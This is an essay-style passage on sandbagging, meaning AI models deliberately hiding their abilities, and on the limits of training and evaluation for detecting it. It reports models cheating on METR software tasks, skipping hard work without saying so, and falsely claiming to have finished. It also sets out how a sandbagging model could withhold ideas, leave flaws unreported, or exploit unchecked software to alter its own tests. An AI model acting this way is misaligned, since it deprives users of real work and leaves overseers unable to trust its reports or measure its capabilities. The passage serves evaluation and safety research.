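When trainers can't tell which of a model's ideas for alignment research would work, as in Carlsmith's example, they can only reward the ones that look good. This still limits sandbagging somewhat, because the trainers can recognise nonsense. But the model can keep withholding its best ideas as long as its second-rate ones look equally good.

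### What training on apparent quality removes

Suppose the model has three possible answers to a research question: an excellent idea, a plausible but mediocre one, and a plainly bad one. The judge gives the bad idea a reward of 0 and each of the others a reward of 1, because it can't tell the excellent idea from the mediocre one. Before training, the model sandbags by usually giving the bad idea.

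| Answer | Real worth | Reward | Probability before training | After REINFORCE | After fine-tuning on passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Mediocre | 4 | 1 | 9% | 98.6% | 90% |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1% | 0% |

In REINFORCE, the average push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. The average reward starts at 0.1, so the push is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 towards the excellent idea and 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 towards the mediocre one. The mediocre idea gets nine times the push only because the model produces it nine times as often. If training continues in small steps until 99% of answers pass, the excellent idea becomes rarer than it was at the start.

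The trainers could instead collect the answers that passed and fine-tune the model to give them in the same proportions. The excellent idea then becomes more common because the bad one is gone, but the model still gives nine mediocre ideas for every excellent one. After either method, almost every answer passes the judge, but the average real worth of an answer is only 4.0 after REINFORCE and 4.6 after fine-tuning, when the model could have reached 10. More training with GRPO wouldn't help, because the multiplier is 0 when every answer in a group passes.

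The problem is worse if the judge prefers the mediocre idea. The judge may pass an excellent idea only 80% of the time because it is unfamiliar, but pass a conventional, mediocre one 95% of the time. Once the average reward rises above 0.8, the excellent idea earns less than average, so training makes it rarer.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI models long, difficult tasks and asking other copies to review the results. The reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated and overstated its results achieved less but looked better. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and not a controlled measurement.

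Human reviewers have a similar problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model is trained for human approval, its remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

### Checks that are costly, slow, noisy or partial

Bowkis and colleagues describe a spectrum from "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, to "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Most tasks fall somewhere in between. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

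A check can be accurate but too expensive to use often. The surest way to find out whether a new method improves the largest AI models is to train one with it, but a developer can afford only a few such runs. Scoring a GRPO group of 64 attempts this way would take 64 training runs for a single update. Developers can test the method on small models instead, but then they have to judge whether the result will hold for the largest ones.

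Success on other tasks takes too long to check. In his August 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the examples of running a successful business and negotiating a trade deal, which are hard to reproduce inside a sealed training environment. Greenblatt suggests that developers could sometimes reward work after the fact. If a model's experiment turns out to have found a good method, for example, they could go back and reinforce what the model did.

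Repeating the judgement many times can make up for noise, provided the judge is right more often than wrong. Suppose a judge comparing an excellent idea with a mediocre one picks the excellent one 55% of the time. The majority of about 270 independent judgements will then be right 95% of the time. But if the judge favours the mediocre idea 55% of the time, that majority will be wrong 95% of the time.

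People can sometimes confirm a problem that a model reports but not its claim that there are no problems. A commenter on a later essay by Carlsmith gave the example of asking an AI system whether a research paper is missing anything. The commenter can usually confirm a gap that the system points out, but has no way to verify a reply that the paper looks good. Training on confirmed gaps would reward a model for the problems it reports without penalising it for those it does not report, unless people had planted them in the paper.

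### Checks that a model can cheat

A task can have an automatic score and still lack a reliable check. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software for running agents. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

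| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged the model's ability partly from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

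None of the three treatments shows how well the model would have done without cheating. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it never showed. Reinforcement learning has the same problem whenever the trainers miss the cheating, because it rewards the cheat as it would a real solution. A sandbagging model could get full reward this way and keep the skill hidden.

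### How much of AI research people can check

In the August interview, Greenblatt calls AI research "pretty verifiable". For example, developers can give an AI eight processors, ask it to train a small language model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, to a fixed loss as fast as possible, and score the AI by how long the training takes.

Greenblatt thinks tasks like speeding up AI training are in some ways better suited to training models than mathematics is. Someone trying to double the speed of a training program can see when they are halfway there, but someone working on a proof often can't tell how close they are to finishing it. Improvements to AI training also tend to add up without interfering with one another. Planting bugs in training programs would also make it possible to check whether a model finds mistakes.

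According to Greenblatt, the least verifiable part of AI research is probably making decisions about large experiments, where researchers get only a few tries. They have to choose which tests to run before a full-scale training run and what to include in it. Small experiments can inform these choices, but the developer may never find out whether a different choice would have worked better.

Patel doubted that training on measurable tasks would teach a model to come up with new ways of thinking about a problem. His example was scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its size, training data and computing power increase. The idea eventually helped developers train better models, but the benefit took much longer to appear than it would in a speed test. Greenblatt replied that AI research depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thought models were more likely to lack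 good intuition about the details of experiments.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about alignment research than about research that makes models more capable. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely deploy a model to find out whether it would do something harmful. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the model they care about.

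Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgements. A model that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. Someone then has to combine the results of many studies. If five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.001%. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that share weights and training data to make such shared errors more common.

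Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about much of this work. He distinguishes tasks in which researchers try to raise a number, normal science, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in typical conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. But he considers a lot of alignment research to be normal science, which people have historically judged fairly well. In the discussion of the paper, he accepted that experimental results still need interpretation, but pointed out that researchers can test their interpretations against plenty of further measurements.

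*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, although they may want help with long transcripts. But following what a model did is easier than judging whether it chose a good question. A sandbagging model could write correct programs and report every measurement accurately while proposing experiments from which its developers would learn very little. Training on the measurable parts of the work would not push it to propose better experiments.

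### Whether effort carries over to open-ended work

Developers could manage without a reliable check on open-ended tasks if training a model to do its best on checkable tasks also made it do its best on open-ended ones. Like Greenblatt's cascade, this depends on the training weakening the model's general tendency to sandbag.

One argument for carry-over is that selective sandbagging takes some skill. The model has to predict which kinds of task appear in training and do well on those while failing others. Redwood Research thinks this could be difficult if the model has to work it out internally before it writes any output.

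Greenblatt also finds it hard to name any area, even one where success is difficult to verify, in which models didn't improve a lot between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He attributes some of this improvement to transfer from other training, though developers can also train directly on human ratings of work such as essays. The improvement shows that skills can transfer to tasks without a reliable check. It is weaker evidence about sandbagging, because nobody has shown that the earlier models were holding back on those tasks.

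Training a model on checkable tasks may not make it work hard on other tasks, mainly because it can often tell from the task itself whether anyone can check the answer. For example, it could guess that there is an answer key for a problem that asks for a number but not for a request to suggest a promising research direction. A model that works hard only when someone can check the result would earn the same rewards on checkable tasks as one that always works hard, so training on those tasks alone would not directly favor the model that always works hard.

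In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt writes that, in his experience, models seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some further tests, it often skipped substantial parts of the project and did not mention this in its report. Models tended to leave out the difficult parts that a program couldn't easily check.

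He did not think the models were sabotaging the work intentionally. He tentatively suggested that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning the omission. He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.

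Controlled experiments provide little direct evidence about whether the effects of training carry over to tasks that nobody can score. The effects spread between subjects in password-locked models and did not spread to Oak's hacking, but researchers could score all of these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of generalisation as an open research problem. Developers would have to predict how the model will behave on those tasks because they can't measure it.

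Researchers could partly simulate open-ended tasks by choosing tasks that have an answer key and hiding the key from the trainers. The trainers would work with a weak judge and any other tasks they could check, and the researchers would use the key only to measure the result. Ryd and colleagues' experiment with weak supervision came close to this. Even a good result would leave some doubt, since a model might recognise that these tasks had definite answers and treat truly open-ended work differently.

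### Telling sandbagging from missing skill or poor training

Weak open-ended work often has an explanation other than sandbagging. Carlsmith describes several ways developers might fail to get good alignment research from a model that is capable of it and isn't scheming. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. They may also have put too little work into training the model for alignment research, or be unable to evaluate its research well enough to improve it. In other cases, the model may lack the skill. In the August interview, Greenblatt expects AI systems that are close to automating AI research to be worse at hard-to-verify tasks, partly because of bad training incentives and partly because they are less capable at such tasks.

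False claims of success aren't proof of sandbagging. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The models could not have been hiding the ability to do these tasks, because nobody could do them. The testers could recognise the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. A developer reading a research proposal usually has no such knowledge to check its claims against.

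A developer can train a model further on a checkable task and see whether its real performance improves. For open-ended tasks, the developer relies on a judge's ratings, and a higher rating may mean only that the work looks better. If the rating stays flat, the model may have reached its limit, it may be holding back, or its work may be improving in ways the judge can't see.

Carlsmith suggests that people can also evaluate the process behind a piece of work, as they do when they have good reason to believe a colleague is trying their best. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. When Greenblatt asked models whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't, which suggests that the omissions weren't just misunderstandings. He couldn't tell whether the models had been aware of the omissions while working, and a model that was sandbagging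 on purpose would have good reason not to admit it.

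## Tasks beyond human ability

As models improve, people lose the ability to demonstrate a task before they lose the ability to recognise success at it. Nobody can demonstrate chess at a level beyond the best human players, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

### What human examples can still bring out

If a chess model is already better than any grandmaster, fine-tuning it on grandmaster games will not reveal its extra ability. Evaluators can then look for that ability with reinforcement learning, using game results as the reward. This should work fairly well in chess, because a typical position has only about 30 legal moves. If the trainers sometimes choose a legal move at random, any particular move the model is avoiding will come up in about one of every 30 random choices, and over many games the results will show whether it was a good one. Random choices will practically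 never produce a mathematical proof several pages long, so a model could hide a proof much more easily than a chess move.

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt recommends starting reinforcement learning from high-quality human examples even when the goal is to surpass them. To earn higher rewards, the model then has to find strategies at least as good as the human ones. It can still hide any ability above that level.

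*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined fine-tuning on a weaker supervisor's answers with reinforcement learning, and found that neither worked reliably alone. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning did not bring out the model's full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, where the score rises without a real improvement. A harder test would use a model that matches its supervisor's level and hides only the ability above it.

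It also becomes harder to say what a model is capable of. If no person can do the task, the 1,000 hypothetical demonstrations used to define "capable" would have to come from a stronger model.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs can be checked even when finding them is far beyond human ability. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Evaluators can use it to check a proof they don't understand, as long as they understand the statement the model is trying to prove. If they forbid extra axioms and the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, a model can't get a false result accepted without exploiting a bug in Lean.

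On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many results from a model that was not yet public, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

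One paper proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of that region. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a mathematician can check its meaning without following the proof.

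People still have to check results that have no Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of errors. Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not verified.

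A verified proof may still prove the wrong statement. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An earlier OpenAI proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the proof covers fluids driven by an outside force, whereas most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without one.

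*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, by Peter Woit of Columbia University, makes a stronger complaint about a later result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI said the result included part of a famous prize problem. According to Woit, the official description of that problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof OpenAI produced. A committee of physicists assessed the work, but Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that they mainly checked whether the formal statements matched the claims made in words.

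A sandbagging model could formalise and prove an easier theorem than the one people wanted. Evaluators can prevent this by writing the formal statement themselves, although doing so takes considerable expertise in a field like Yang–Mills theory.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. They gave a chatbot an argument that used the wrong factors to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, they found a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean code uses five.

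They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof is enough for evaluators who want to know whether a model can prove a theorem. It may not be enough if they also want to learn the method, because the model could leave the important idea out of its written explanation and Lean would not detect the omission.

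Lean also can't reveal a proof that a model is hiding. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, and an unsolved problem looks the same whether the model couldn't find a proof or withheld one. There is no evidence that it withheld any. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, for the sake of open science. Evaluators looking for sandbagging would also want that list, to see whether the model failed on problems easier than the ones it solved.

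Waiting for a model to reveal a proof by accident would take a lot of computing. The average result in the release used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each attempt took three hours and a model wrote down a proof it knew in only one of every million attempts, evaluators would need about 240 years of running time for a 50% chance of seeing it, though many copies could run at once.

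### Results that take years to appear

Suppose a model can design a drug that prevents dementia but deliberately proposes mediocre ones. Doctors could tell that a drug worked because fewer people taking it would develop dementia, but a trial might take ten years. The experiments with password-locked models used 50 rounds of expert iteration. With one ten-year trial per round, the same procedure would take 500 years.

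The trainers could reward an earlier sign, such as a change in a blood test, but the model might then propose drugs that improve the test result without preventing dementia. Experts can't solve this by reading the proposals, since the best design may depend on biology that nobody understands yet.

Old cases are quicker to score. For example, trainers could ask the model to choose between drugs whose trials have already finished, then reveal which one worked. But the model may remember the results, and choosing well between existing drugs is a different skill from designing a better one.

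### Critics that stay silent

People may be able to judge work that is too difficult for them if they have help from AI critics, models that look for flaws in a program, plan or argument. In one version, called debate, two models criticise each other's arguments and a person decides between them. These methods rely on the fact that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to understand once a critic points it out.

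Bastounis and colleagues used a model this way when they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to look for differences between one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. After 3 minutes and 24 seconds, it reported the extra derivative and gave page and line numbers, so they could look up the passages themselves. They had already suspected this lemma, so the example doesn't show that the model would have reported the problem if asked about the whole paper.

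Training critics on inserted flaws, as Greenblatt proposes, can correct some of their deliberate failures to report flaws. In a debate, people would need to insert flaws into both the work under discussion and the other model's arguments.

Inserting a flaw is easier than finding one. Someone who changes a sign in a 1,000-page calculation knows where the error is, even if no reader would notice it. But people can insert only the kinds of flaws they can think of. If the critic finds a weakness that depends on an idea no person has had, it can safely infer that nobody planted it. It can then leave the weakness unreported, and training will not correct the omission.

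Greenblatt also suggests comparing models of different sizes. If larger critics report more confirmed flaws up to a certain size and fewer after that, the largest ones may be holding back. This comparison would miss critics that improve steadily with size but always report fewer flaws than they could.

### Using models to check further tasks

Carlsmith hoped that people could use models to extend the range of tasks they can check. He starts with a set S of tasks that people can check without AI help. If his hypothesis is true of S, people can get even uncooperative models to do those tasks. With the models' help, people can then check a larger set, S+. If the hypothesis is also true of S+, they can repeat the process to reach S++, and so on.

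For example, people can confirm a security flaw when a model shows them how to exploit it, so finding such flaws belongs to S. A model trained to find them could help people check whether a large new program is secure. They could then train another model to write secure programs, and use those programs to run more demanding tests.

Suppose the model that looks for flaws reports every kind except one, and nobody knows about the exception. People treat a program as secure when this model finds no flaws. The model that writes programs then earns the same reward whether or not it leaves in the unreported kind of flaw, so training doesn't discourage it from doing so. At the next step, people run their tests on software that contains the flaw. A model that knew about it could break into the software and change its own test results.

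Even a few exceptions can affect many checks. If 1% of checks are unsound, and each check at the next level depends on 20 of them, about 18% of the checks at that next level will depend on at least one unsound check. One level higher, about 98% will. This assumes that exceptions occur at random and that one unsound check ruins everything that depends on it. People could do better by comparing the work of several models, but not if all the models have the same exception.

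Sandbagging does much less damage when each step depends on a success people can verify. If a model withholds a useful lemma, later theorems become harder to prove, but the Lean proof checker still won't accept a false one. Sandbagging is dangerous in steps where people treat a model's failure to report a problem as evidence that there is none. Carlsmith noted that it is hard to use a model to find out whether any security flaws remain in a system unless sandbagging can be ruled out.

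### Why the hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models

Carlsmith limited his hypothesis to models that are not "wildly superhuman". A model more capable than that might be able to fake the evidence of success. Training would then reinforce the faking, and the real skill would stay hidden. Carlsmith thought people would often be able to rule this out, but that depends on how good the model is at deceiving them.

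A sufficiently capable model might also know exactly what people can't demonstrate, and so when it can safely fail. Carlsmith thought a key question was how confident a model would be about this. The model also has to guess what people could demonstrate with help from other AI systems, which adds to its uncertainty. Carlsmith stressed that this uncertainty, rather than the power of training, is what prevents sandbagging in this case.

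Gradient hacking could protect a model even when people have demonstrations. Carlsmith also assumed that the model could not escape its test environment while attempting the task. That assumption is hard to meet in the blue banana case, where trainers might run hundreds of thousands of hacking attempts.

This limit concerns a model's ability to deceive evaluators, predict what they know, influence its own training and escape. OpenAI's model proved theorems that no person had proved, but that is little evidence that it has any of these abilities. A model could be far better than people at mathematics and still fall within the hypothesis. Evaluators would have to test the other abilities separately, and a model might sandbag on those tests too.

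### How long evaluators can trust what a model does

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger estimates that fine-tuning on matched examples will stay trustworthy until models are well into the superhuman range. He bases this on how difficult gradient hacking seems, not on an experiment. In its essay on elicitation, Redwood Research is more concerned about ordinary failures. Fine-tuning might need more examples than evaluators have, or might not work at all on models with deeply recurrent architectures, which repeatedly feed their internal results back into themselves.

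Hubinger's estimate also doesn't help with tasks for which nobody has examples. Machine-checked proofs offer a partial solution, because once one model has proved a theorem, people can use the proof to train another. With a few hundred verified proofs that a new model hadn't seen in pre-training, they could fine-tune it on a random half and test it on the rest, which is the kind of evaluation Hubinger trusted. The result would still be only a lower bound on the new model's ability, although the examples could now be better than any human's.

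Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, is much more pessimistic. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he argues that a system which understands its strategic situation can choose its outputs to deceive the people watching, including about how intelligent it is. People therefore can't rely on its behaviour to learn anything it might want to hide.

Shulman's interview with Patel contains a possible reply. Patel brought up a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who had to do real research to keep his job but could still pass secrets. Shulman answered that nobody had connected the spy's nervous system to a signal of his supervisors' praise, or changed his brain slightly whenever he happened to help or hinder the project. Training does change a model this way, so the model may lose the motives that led it to deceive people.

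This reply is most convincing when people have demonstrations. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger on tasks where people can check answers but can't demonstrate solutions, since a long run of failures may mean only that the model failed deliberately. The argument is weaker when the model succeeds. A model can withhold a proof, but if it writes one that Lean accepts, people know it could prove the theorem.

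## What a failed attempt to train a dangerous skill shows

If a model breaks into a test computer after training, without cheating, evaluators know that the trained model has the skill. If it still fails, the failure is evidence that the model lacks the skill only to the extent that training would have exposed the skill if the model had it.

Developers may still want to act on a failure. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger sketches a simplified policy where the developer first tests capabilities. If the trend suggests that the next model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer may train it. Otherwise, the developer also has to test whether the model would try. Under this policy, the developer would skip the second test if the model hid a dangerous skill well enough.

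### How far a failure should lower the estimate

Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and a model without the skill never passes their test. Let e be the probability that training would expose the skill if the model had it. Training can fail because it missed a skill that was there, which has a probability of 0.3 × (1 − e), or because there was nothing to find, which has a probability of 0.7. After a failure, the probability that the model has the skill is therefore

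0.3(1 − e) / [0.3(1 − e) + 0.7]

| Chance that training exposes a skill the model has | Probability of the skill after a failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 98% | 0.8% |

A success raises the probability to 100% in every row except the top one, where success never happens. A failure is strong evidence only near the bottom of the table.

Repeating a weak method helps if its failures are independent. If each of ten independent attempts has a 20% chance of exposing the skill, there is an 89% chance that at least one will expose it, and ten failures would lower the probability that the model has the skill to about 4%. But a model that knows which action to avoid will probably avoid it all ten times. If there is a 10% chance that a model with the skill would resist everything the evaluators can do, the probability that it has the skill never falls below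 about 4%, however long they train.

### Four dangerous skills compared

Training is more likely to expose a skill if evaluators can check and demonstrate it. For the most dangerous skills, they also have to replace the real task with a safe one.

| Skill | Can evaluators check it? | Can they demonstrate it? | Safe substitute | What the substitute leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a test computer | Yes, automatically | Yes for known flaws, no for unknown ones | Hacking exercises and simulated networks | Large real networks with people defending them |
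| Answering biology questions with known answers | Yes | Yes, from the answer key | None needed | Whether the knowledge would help anyone in a laboratory |
| Planning a real biological attack | Only by expert judgement | No | Expert ratings of plans, or a defensive exercise | Whether a plan would work |
| Persuading people over months | Slowly, and only with willing participants | Partly | Simulated people | How real people respond over time |

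A failure is most informative for the biology questions, because evaluators can fine-tune the model on matched examples. It is also informative for some less obvious skills. A comment under *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* describes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) that depends on a model being bad at recognising its own writing. Evaluators know who wrote each text, so they can produce as many correct answers as they need and use fine-tuning to put an upper limit on the skill. The comment adds that ruling out gradient hacking was still a "missing piece" of the argument.

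If a model still fails to break into a system after being trained to do so, the failure is good evidence that it lacks the skill when people know the flaw and can demonstrate how to exploit it, but weak evidence when only the model knows the flaw.

Nobody can score a real biological attack, so evaluators ask experts to judge plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Some of this spread may come from differences among the users, since Anthropic's own science fellows, who also took part, found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information.

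### What safe substitutes measure

In one of Anthropic's substitute exercises, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model let generalists largely make up for their lack of expertise in this scenario.

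A defensive exercise, such as protecting crops, may reveal more of a sandbagging model's ability than a dangerous one, because the model has less reason to hold back. If the model does much better on the defensive task than on a dangerous task needing similar knowledge, the gap is a reason to suspect sandbagging, although refusals could also cause it. But defence and attack require some different skills, and the exercise ended with a written plan without testing whether anyone could carry it out.

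The scoring of a substitute task can also be faulty. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test in which a model designs DNA fragments, because it is "increasingly concerned" that the results don't indicate whether the designs would work. The scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would do nothing. If so, a passing score doesn't prove that the model has the skill, and a failing score may not mean that it did the task wrong.

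Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's persuasion by having it run an influence campaign against simulated people. A helpful-only version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive", partly because the targets weren't human and partly because the test seems to have become too easy to separate strong models. In July, Anthropic had reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own. Simulated targets should make people cautious about low scores too, because a model that has learned how real people behave might do poorly against simulated ones.

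### OpenAI's attempt to train the worst case

In 2025, while preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained the model on the dangerous skills it was testing for. Anyone could fine-tune the model after its release, so tests of the released version would not show what it could do with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software and several million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

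The researchers used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing, then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version practised with a web browser on existing question sets and on laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. Its scores improved substantially on many tests. It passed the experts' baseline on one set of questions where the released model had scored 0 because it refused to answer. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

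For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition exercises, mostly below professional level, and tested it on professional ones. Its score rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model they tested scored 0% unless it received hints.

The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on demonstrations, using a precursor of o3's successful attempts at the training exercises, but this brought no improvement. The lack of improvement makes it less likely that the model was holding back on hacking in general, since training on demonstrations usually removes that kind of sandbagging. But the exercises were easier than the test, and none involved a previously unknown flaw in real software. The same training might not have changed a model that hid its ability only on hard or unfamiliar targets.

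Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The model did solve some professional exercises, so reinforcement learning would have had successes to reward on similar exercises. From repeated attempts, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of them at least once.

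Overall, the trained versions did not match o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level for both risks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". Wallace and colleagues were more guarded, warning that they "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation" because their training data was limited and their software for running agents was simple. They also warned that most of their tests were "benign proxies".

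OpenAI's gpt-oss study did not discuss sandbagging. Jang and colleagues based the biology tests for their resistant models on it, and warn that capability estimates may be "falsely reassuring" when reinforcement learning fails to bring out a hidden skill. There is no sign that gpt-oss was hiding anything, and its biology scores rose under training. Still, OpenAI's method could have missed a skill that a model deliberately hid.

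### What developers and institutes reported in 2026

Anthropic describes expert panels, research tools and helpful-only versions of the model in its account of the biology tests on Mythos 5.1, but no training on the tested tasks. It used an earlier helpful-only version for several tests because the final model tended to refuse. Even that version sometimes refused or did poorly on a small share of the biology tasks that could serve harmful ends, though Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

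Using a helpful-only version of a model deals with open refusals, which are easy to see, but it may do little about a model that pretends to try. In the auditing game, helpful-only training did not bring out the hidden skills of Cedar and Oak.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging separately, in what it calls a "lightweight black-box audit". It took 500 random transcripts of the helpful-only version on biology tests and 300 of Mythos 5.1 on hacking tests, and had another model rate them for signs of sandbagging. None scored above 1 out of 10. If 0.6% of the biology transcripts had contained sandbagging that the rater could recognise, a sample of 500 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one such transcript.

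The audit provides little evidence about sandbagging that leaves no visible sign. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Researchers also used software that translates the model's internal activity into words, and found cases where an early version seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. It behaved well in those cases, so they aren't evidence of sandbagging, but they are a reason not to rely on the written reasoning alone.

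Anthropic ran a similar audit in February on 1,000 transcripts from several versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reasoned that a model might not always mention sandbagging but would probably mention it at least once. He doubted that this would remain true, and expected it to fail just when sandbagging became most dangerous. Taylor and colleagues' investigators did poorly before they could train the models, which gives his doubt some support.

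Anthropic's most important negative result is its judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It cited "weak novel ideation, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration" and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These are failures at open-ended work, and a model could fake all of them fairly easily, though there is no evidence that Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic suggested that some of these weaknesses may be worse in the helpful-only version, which would make the tests underestimate the model even without sandbagging.

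The judgement was already uncertain in June, when Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic still thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic did not rely on a negative result for known weapons. It could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make one, so it applied the safeguards it would use if the model could. With those safeguards in place, it matters little if the model has been hiding the skill. A developer can't do this for every possible skill, because safeguards also block legitimate work.

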